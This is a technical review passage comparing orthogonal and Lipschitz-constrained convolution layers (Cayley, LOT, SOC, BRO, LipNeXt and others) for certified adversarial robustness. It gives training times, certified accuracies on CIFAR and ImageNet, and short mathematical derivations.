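Trockman and Kolter timed KWLarge with three kinds of layer at several widths. The table gives the average number of seconds per epoch, which is one pass through the training images.

| Width | Cayley | BCOP | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 53.7 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 32.3 | 136.0 | 131.4 |
| 6 | 133.4 | 1,050.6 | 1,035.0 |
| 8 | 260.3 | – | – |

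(They ran the original width on a different graphics processor from the others. At eight times the width, BCOP exceeded the time and memory they had available.)

The Cayley network is more than twice as fast as the BCOP network at the original width and almost eight times as fast at six times that width. Much of this advantage probably comes from the fully connected layers rather than the convolutions. BCOP and RKO build their convolutions quite differently, yet their times are within 4% of each other at the two largest widths they share. Both use the older iterative method in their fully connected layers, so that method probably accounts for most of their time in the wide networks.

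The Cayley layer loses this advantage in the wider of two residual networks. In the nine-layer ResNet9, an epoch took 43.9 seconds with Cayley layers, 48.0 with BCOP and 14.6 with plain convolutions. In the wider WideResNet10-10, it took 210.6 seconds with Cayley layers, 109.4 with BCOP and 48.4 with plain convolutions. The plain versions kept the Cayley transform in their fully connected layers. Removing it there too saved only 2.3 seconds in the wider network, so nearly all the additional time came from the convolutions. Trockman and Kolter attribute the reversal to larger grids and more channels, as the formula c³n²/2 would predict.

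Trockman and Kolter also timed single layers. The Cayley layer did particularly well on small grids, with large kernels, and with unequal numbers of input and output channels, where it inverts only matrices of the smaller size. BCOP tended to be faster on very large images and on fairly large ones with many channels. Enlarging the kernel doesn't slow the Cayley layer, because it pads every kernel to the size of the grid anyway. The kernels of size 5 in their most accurate network therefore took essentially no more time than smaller ones would have.

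Xu and colleagues say LOT's main limitation is the time and memory that Newton's iteration takes during training, but they report times only for evaluation. They measured how many seconds a full pass through the test images took on one graphics processor.

| Layers in LipConvnet | SOC | LOT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.34 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 5.14 | 1.96 |
| 40 | 8.67 | 3.60 |

LOT takes 38% to 62% as long as SOC. The paper's abstract gives one third, which is roughly the ratio for each additional layer. Going from 5 to 40 layers adds 6.4 seconds for SOC and 2.2 seconds for LOT. SOC has to sum its series again for every image.

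### The same network and the same training time

Researchers usually train each network for a fixed number of epochs, which hides the extra time a slow layer takes. Prach and colleagues instead fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Their networks shared the same architecture, loss function and optimizer, and came in four sizes from 1.6 million to about 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer and size, they tried 16 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs and kept the pair with the best certified accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images.

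The networks contain no residual connections, so LOT lacked the averaging that accounted for most of its lead over SOC at 20 layers. The study also compares the Cayley layer and LOT in the same network, which neither of the original papers did. The table shows their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, in percent. The seconds per epoch are calculated from the number of epochs that fit into two hours.

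| Parameters | Layer | Seconds per epoch | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | Cayley | 20 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| 1.6 million | LOT | 32 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| 6.3 million | Cayley | 34 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| 6.3 million | LOT | 106 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| 25 million | Cayley | 103 | 55.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| 25 million | LOT | 655 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| 100 million | Cayley | 424 | 45.9 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

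An epoch takes 1.6 times as long with LOT as with Cayley layers in the smallest network, 3.1 times as long in the next size up, and 6.4 times as long at 25 million parameters. These ratios are far below 40, the ratio of the multiplication counts. Small matrices leave much of a graphics processor idle, and both networks spend time on other operations. The ratio grows with the width, as one would expect if the matrix computations take up a growing share of the running time.

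After 24 hours, LOT leads by 3.9 points in the smallest network and by 3.5 in the next. At 25 million parameters, it trails by 2.3 points. It had completed about 130 epochs by then, compared with 840 for the Cayley network, and its accuracy was still rising quickly, by four points between 10 and 24 hours. The tuning may also have disadvantaged this larger LOT network, because each two-hour trial run lasted only 11 epochs.

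LOT learns more per epoch, at least in the two smaller networks. With 6.3 million parameters, LOT reached 64.6% after about 820 epochs, while the Cayley network reached 60.0% after about 1,070. So a faster Cayley layer would not necessarily match LOT. For both layers, adding parameters eventually stopped helping. The Cayley network with 100 million parameters had lower certified accuracy than the one with 6.3 million at every training time, because it completed far fewer epochs.

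Prach and colleagues attribute LOT's lead over the Cayley layer to its initialization. All the convolutions in their networks have equal numbers of input and output channels, so every LOT layer starts as the identity, while the Cayley layers start from random kernels. They suspect that alternating MaxMin with layers that are not close to the identity makes the network's outputs for different images more alike, which shrinks the margins.

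If this explanation is correct, LOT's lead over the Cayley layer does not depend on the inverse square root. A Cayley layer is also close to the identity when its weights are small, so it could start near the identity too. The study did not include a Cayley network that starts this way. It does rule out averaging as the source of LOT's lead in these networks, although its tables have no measure of spread.

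The results on two other data sets follow the same pattern. With 6.3 million parameters and 24 hours of training, LOT reached 32.5% on CIFAR-100 and the Cayley layer reached 30.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, LOT reached 21.9% and the Cayley layer 19.5%. At 25 million parameters, the Cayley layer was about one percentage point ahead on both data sets.

Prach and colleagues also tested the layers on much larger images from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. At 256 by 256 pixels, a Cayley layer in the first stage has to invert 33,024 blocks instead of 544. They added three stages to their networks and reduced the number of channels in the first stage to between 4 and 16, which kept the number of parameters about the same. After 24 hours of training, the Cayley network with 6.3 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 75.8%, and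 the one with 25 million had 71.7%. The only LOT result on these images is for the smaller network after two hours of training. It reached 55.7%, ten points more than the Cayley network in the same time, although LOT completed 33 epochs and Cayley completed 81.

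## 2023 to 2026: cheaper transforms and networks that avoid the Fourier domain

The Cayley layer and LOT follow the same procedure. They take the Fourier transform of a trained kernel, make the matrix at each frequency unitary, and apply the result as a linear layer followed by an activation. They repeat the matrix computation after every weight update. Later designs each dropped a different part of this procedure.

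### The activation inside the layer

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, kept the Cayley transform at every frequency but moved the activation inside the layer. Their Sandwich layer computes

h_out = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b).

Here σ is an activation with slope between 0 and 1, such as ReLU, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with trained positive entries. The matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, so the rows of the block matrix [A B] are orthonormal. The Cayley transform for unequal numbers of channels produces such a pair.

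Comparing the layer's outputs for two inputs shows that it is 1-Lipschitz. The activation multiplies the difference in each hidden number by some factor between 0 and 1, and S is the diagonal matrix of these factors. Diagonal matrices commute, so Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel, and the outputs differ by 2AᵀSB times the difference between the inputs. If G = [A B], the eigenvalues of GᵀSG lie between 0 and 1, so the singular values of GᵀSG − ½I are at most ½. AᵀSB is an off-diagonal block of that matrix, so its singular values are also at most ½, and those of 2AᵀSB are at most 1.

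Wang and Manchester made the change because bounding linear layers and activations separately gives a loose bound. Computing the absolute value is a small example. Let B be the column (1, −1)/√2, let all four entries of A be ½, and let Ψ = I. The layer maps a number x to (x, −x), ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and the output is (|x|/√2, |x|/√2), which has length |x|. Adding the two entries and dividing by √2 gives |x|. The matrices before and after ReLU each have a largest singular value of √2, so multiplying their bounds gives 2, although the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1. Anil and colleagues had proved that a ReLU network cannot compute the absolute value if every weight matrix has a largest singular value of at most 1.

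The Sandwich layer takes at least as much computation as the Cayley layer. On a 32 by 32 grid, both invert 544 complex matrices, but the Sandwich layer needs four Fourier transforms per image instead of two because its activation works on pixels. On CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network had a certified accuracy of 35.3% at a radius of 36/255 and 20.3% at 108/255, compared with 35.2% and 16.2% for a 20-layer LOT network. The networks and losses differed, so the gap at the larger radius may not come from the layer.

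Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found a condition that produces 1-Lipschitz layers without matrix inverses or Fourier transforms. If T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, then both

WT^(−1/2)x + b and x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b)

are 1-Lipschitz functions of x. With T = ‖W‖²I, these are spectral normalization and the layer of Meunier and colleagues. Another choice sets each entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW. In the first formula this gives the Almost Orthogonal Layer (AOL), which in practice becomes nearly orthogonal during training. Araujo and colleagues used the second formula and added trained weights to the sums, which gives the SDP-based Lipschitz Layer (SLL).

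According to an October 2023 note on the first page of the SLL paper, an implementation error made the original results inaccurate. Some comparison tables give the largest SLL network a certified accuracy of 51.3% at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, while later ones give 47.1%, presumably the corrected figure.

### Cholesky factors for the dense layers

Hu, Leino and colleagues (*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, 2023) made only the fully connected layers orthogonal. They thought certified networks were too limited to fit their training data, and that adding convolutional blocks helped little because looseness in the layers' Lipschitz bounds compounds with depth. So they added eight dense layers of 2,048 neurons to the end of LiResNet, an existing network with 12 residual convolutions.

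These dense layers use the Cholesky decomposition, which writes VVᵀ as LLᵀ with a lower triangular matrix L. The orthogonal matrix is

W = L⁻¹V,

since WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)L⁻ᵀ = I. LOT also multiplies V by an inverse root of VVᵀ, but it uses the symmetric root. The triangular one gives the result of the Gram–Schmidt process, which goes through the rows in order and removes from each the components along earlier rows. For a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), it leaves the first row alone and changes the second to (0, 1). LOT would turn both, to (0.894, −0.447) and (0.447, 0.894).

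Hu and colleagues knew of no theory that favored one orthogonalization method over the others, and chose the Cholesky method after comparing several. They report that it is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. They orthogonalize I + V instead of V to make deep stacks easier to train.

They left the convolutions unconstrained. Training computes the Lipschitz constant of each convolution and includes the resulting bound in the loss, so gradient descent limits it. This avoids the Fourier domain but requires estimating the largest singular value of every convolution.

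The network reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 70.0% for the earlier LiResNet. Most of this gain came from the training data. Both networks trained on additional images from a diffusion model, but for the new one Hu and colleagues used a better diffusion model and discarded the 20% of images that a separate classifier rated lowest. That classifier was trained on 940 million other photographs, so the selection used some information from outside CIFAR-10. When Lai and colleagues retrained the new network without generated images, it reached 69.8%.

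### BRO: a reflection at each frequency

Lai and colleagues returned to the Fourier domain with a cheaper formula. Their BRO (Block Reflector Orthogonal) layer has a trained kernel with c output channels but only n input channels, where n is smaller than c. Its frequency block V is therefore a tall matrix, and the layer computes

W = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V*.

The matrix P = V(V*V)⁻¹V* projects onto the subspace that the columns of V span. It satisfies P* = P and P² = P, so

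W*W = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I,

and W is unitary. Geometrically, W is a reflection: it reverses the part of a signal that lies in the subspace and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The formula treats conjugate blocks alike, so the finished kernel is real.

BRO inverts V*V, which has only n rows and columns. With n = c/2, this takes an eighth as many multiplications as inverting a c by c matrix, but the products that form W take more than the inversion. In total, BRO needs about 1.1c³ multiplications per frequency with n = c/2 and 0.16c³ with n = c/8. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley code takes about 2c³, but half of that is an unnecessary product, so an efficient version would take about c³. BRO therefore saves no arithmetic over that version at half rank, but clearly does at lower ranks.

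A tall block is also easier to invert accurately. In a random complex matrix with 64 rows and 32 columns, the largest singular value is typically about five times the smallest, while in a square one it is typically more than 100 times the smallest. When Lai and colleagues initialized LOT layers that had square blocks with ordinary random weights instead of the identity, the layers were still not orthogonal after 50 Newton steps.

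The simpler formula represents a smaller set of convolutions. Every eigenvalue of W is 1 or −1, with n of them equal to −1. Applying W twice therefore returns the original signal, so a single BRO layer can't turn a pair of channels by 90 degrees or shift all channels by one pixel. The BRO blocks form a space of 2n(c − n) dimensions, which reaches its maximum of c²/2 at n = c/2, compared with c² dimensions for all unitary c by c matrices.

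Stacking BRO layers helps because two reflections make a rotation. For example, one layer can swap two channels, and another can swap them while shifting one a pixel forward and the other a pixel back. The second layer has V = (1, −e^(−iθ)) at a frequency where a one-pixel shift multiplies the wave by e^(−iθ). Together, the two layers shift the channels in opposite directions without swapping them. But no stack of BRO layers without activations between them can shift one channel and leave the others in place. Every BRO block has determinant 1 or −1, so any product of these blocks does too, while shifting one channel by a pixel has determinant e^(−iθ).

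Lai and colleagues tested several ranks on CIFAR-100. The rank n = c/2 gave the highest clean accuracy but the lowest certified accuracy at all three radii in both networks, although they concluded that it gave the best results. In the wider network, n = c/8 had a certified accuracy of 40.2% at 36/255, against 39.7% for n = c/2, and an epoch took 1.57 minutes instead of 2.82. The differences in accuracy are small, but these results give no reason to use the slower, higher rank if certified accuracy is the goal.

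### BRO against Cayley, LOT and SOC

Lai and colleagues also introduced a loss, logit annealing, which affects most of their comparisons. It is

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class. Before computing p, the loss subtracts 2 from the correct class's score and divides all scores by T = 0.75, which makes training seek a margin. With β = 5, the factor (1 − p)^β nearly removes an image from the loss once its margin is large. At p = 0.9, for example, it is 0.00001. Certificate regularization, by contrast, rewards additional margin at the same rate however large the margin already is. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and should spend it on images with small margins.

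The following results are for the 10-layer LipConvnet on CIFAR-100, with n = c/8 for BRO. Width is the number of channels in the first stage. The accuracy columns give certified accuracy (%) at 36/255 for each loss.

| Width | Layer | Certificate regularization | Logit annealing | Training time | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | SOC | 34.3 | 34.7 | 19.2 | 5.3 |
| 32 | LOT | 34.8 | 35.5 | 52.7 | 1.4 |
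| 32 | BRO | 34.7 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 |
| 64 | SOC | 34.8 | 35.5 | 53.1 | 12.4 |
| 64 | LOT | 35.4 | 36.1 | 301.8 | 5.8 |
| 64 | BRO | 35.6 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

(The original caption gives the unit of time as both seconds and minutes. Seconds per epoch is more plausible, since 200 epochs of 302 minutes would take six weeks.)

BRO is slightly less accurate than LOT in the narrow network and 0.2 to 0.6 points more accurate in the wide one. The choice of loss function affects accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points, usually more than the choice between BRO and LOT. Training time differs much more, with BRO training 3.0 times as fast as LOT at width 32 and 4.7 times as fast at width 64. BRO is not always faster than SOC. On Tiny ImageNet, LOT ran out of memory above width 32, but BRO did not.

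Lai and colleagues made the comparison with the Cayley layer in a larger network, LiResNet, using generated training images and the new loss. They replaced only the layers in its convolutional backbone, but had to use fewer Cayley and LOT layers to fit in memory. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Layer | Backbone layers | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
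| Cayley | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| Regularized convolution | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |

The Cayley network has half as many layers as BRO but is only 0.6 points behind it at 36/255. BRO leads SOC by 0.1 points, and a network with two LOT layers is within two points of one with twelve BRO layers. In this setting, how a layer enforces its Lipschitz bound has little effect on accuracy.

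BRO's advantage over the Cayley layer is that twice as many BRO layers fit into memory. At half rank, BRO needs about a quarter less memory per layer than Cayley. Lai and colleagues estimate that it needs slightly more, because they count four full-size (c by c) arrays for BRO and three for Cayley, but three of BRO's four arrays are smaller than that.

BRONet, the network they designed around the layer, combines 12 BRO convolutions with eight dense layers that use the Cholesky method. Trained without generated images, it reached 70.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.8% for LiResNet. The new loss raised this to 70.6% but lowered BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. On ImageNet, the BRO layers and a new pooling layer together raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.4%, and the loss raised it to 37.6%.

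### LipNeXt: orthogonal matrices without a formula

All the orthogonal layers so far train free weights and turn them into an orthogonal matrix with some formula. In LipNeXt, by contrast, the orthogonal matrix is itself the trained weight. Hu and colleagues start with an orthogonal matrix X and use an optimizer whose updates keep it orthogonal:

X → X exp(Δ).

The optimizer first removes the part of the gradient that would make X less orthogonal. It then uses the rest, scaled by the learning rate, to compute a skew-symmetric matrix Δ. The exponential of Δ is orthogonal, so its product with X is too. SOC takes the exponential of a matrix that contains all the layer's weights. In LipNeXt, Δ contains only one update and is usually tiny, so the first few terms of the exponential series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, the optimizer computes only I + Δ + Δ²/2. An update adds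 at most five matrix multiplications, and the forward and backward passes need no matrix inverse or root.

The short series produces a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. Multiplying I + Δ + Δ²/2 by its transpose gives I + Δ⁴/4, so each step stretches some directions slightly, by at most about 2 parts in 10 million at the size limit for this series. The errors accumulate because every such step stretches, so at the end of each epoch the optimizer replaces X with its polar factor, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

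The optimizer works on square matrices, not kernels, so LipNeXt uses fixed shifts to combine neighboring pixels. Each block multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy was only 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then keeps its values in place.

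Hu and colleagues call this design convolution-free, but the step with R and the shifts is mathematically an orthogonal convolution. If one-pixel shifts down and to the right multiply a wave by e^(−iθ) and e^(−iφ), its frequency block is

P₀ + e^(−iθ)P₁ + e^(iθ)P₂ + e^(−iφ)P₃ + e^(iφ)P₄,

where the P's project onto perpendicular subspaces and add up to I. The building step of BCOP, P + e^(−iθ)(I − P), has the same form with two subspaces instead of five. Both methods fix the dimensions of the subspaces in advance. What LipNeXt avoids is computing a kernel and using a convolution program to apply it.

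They avoid Fourier layers for practical reasons. These layers require complex arithmetic in both the forward and backward passes. According to Hu and colleagues, common software has no efficient low-precision complex numbers, so the layers need about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, which current processors handle particularly fast. On the same eight-processor machine, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

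### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table shows the resulting progress on CIFAR-10, in percent. The older networks also differ from the newer ones in size, architecture and loss.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, triple width | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 18 million | no | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
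| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

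At about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher than BRONet's by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 at 108/255. Making LipNeXt four times as large adds two points at the smallest radius but lowers accuracy at the other two. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small data set. Generated images raise BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255, far more than switching to a LipNeXt of similar size does. Without generated images, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is about ten points below the smaller LipNeXt's.

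Many images that withstand attack are still not certified, especially at larger radii. A smaller BRONet had a certified accuracy of 69.9% at a radius of 36/255, while 76.1% of the test images withstood AutoAttack. At 108/255 the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%.

Hu and colleagues trained much larger networks on ImageNet. Their LipNeXt networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters had certified accuracies of 40.3% and 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 37.6% for BRONet. BRONet reached 40.7% after training on 2 million generated images, but LipNeXt did not use generated images in this comparison. At a radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt network had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

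In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at that radius, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 64 layers raised accuracy from 26.2% to 26.9%, and more layers brought no further gain.

### Small kernels in pixels

The software library *Orthogonium* also avoids the Fourier domain. All five kinds of convolutional layer in its main collection work directly on pixels, including AOL, SLL and a version of SOC. The default is Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution (AOC), which multiplies a BCOP kernel and an RKO kernel into one small kernel that ordinary convolution software can apply. BCOP mixes neighboring pixels, and RKO handles the stride. RKO is exactly orthogonal when the window moves by its own width, because the patches then don't overlap. On ImageNet, training takes at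 most 13% longer than with plain convolutions.

AOC also supports features that many newer architectures need, such as dilation, in which the window skips pixels, so the object detector *LipSSD* uses AOC for its one dilated convolution.

The fifth layer, still under development, is a Sandwich layer that replaces the Cayley transform at each frequency with an AOC kernel. This avoids complex numbers and a computation that can be too demanding for images of 224 by 224 pixels. For dense layers, the library still offers the Cayley transform, which needs only one real matrix inverse there, as well as the Cholesky method and three others.

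The library's tests also revealed a fault in the original code for the Householder activation, which lacked a factor of 1/√2 and could stretch distances by √2. The formula itself preserves length when its vector has length 1. If the code behind a published result had this fault, the certified radii would be too large. The best LOT and SOC results of 2022 used Householder activations, so they would be worth checking. The results with MaxMin are not affected.

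AOC computes its kernel from unconstrained weights, and LipNeXt trains only the matrices around its fixed shifts, so neither optimizes directly over small orthogonal kernels. Brau and colleagues know of no rule that updates a kernel directly and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz, and they list this as an open question.

The update used in LipNeXt does not work directly for small convolution kernels, because it multiplies the current weight by another matrix. Multiplying two kernels gives a wider one, and cropping it generally destroys orthogonality. An optimizer could instead update a kernel as large as the image at each frequency, but that would bring back the Fourier transform and the computation it requires. Even if an update kept kernels small, it could not gradually take a kernel from one to another of the disconnected pieces that Li and colleagues found among small orthogonal kernels.
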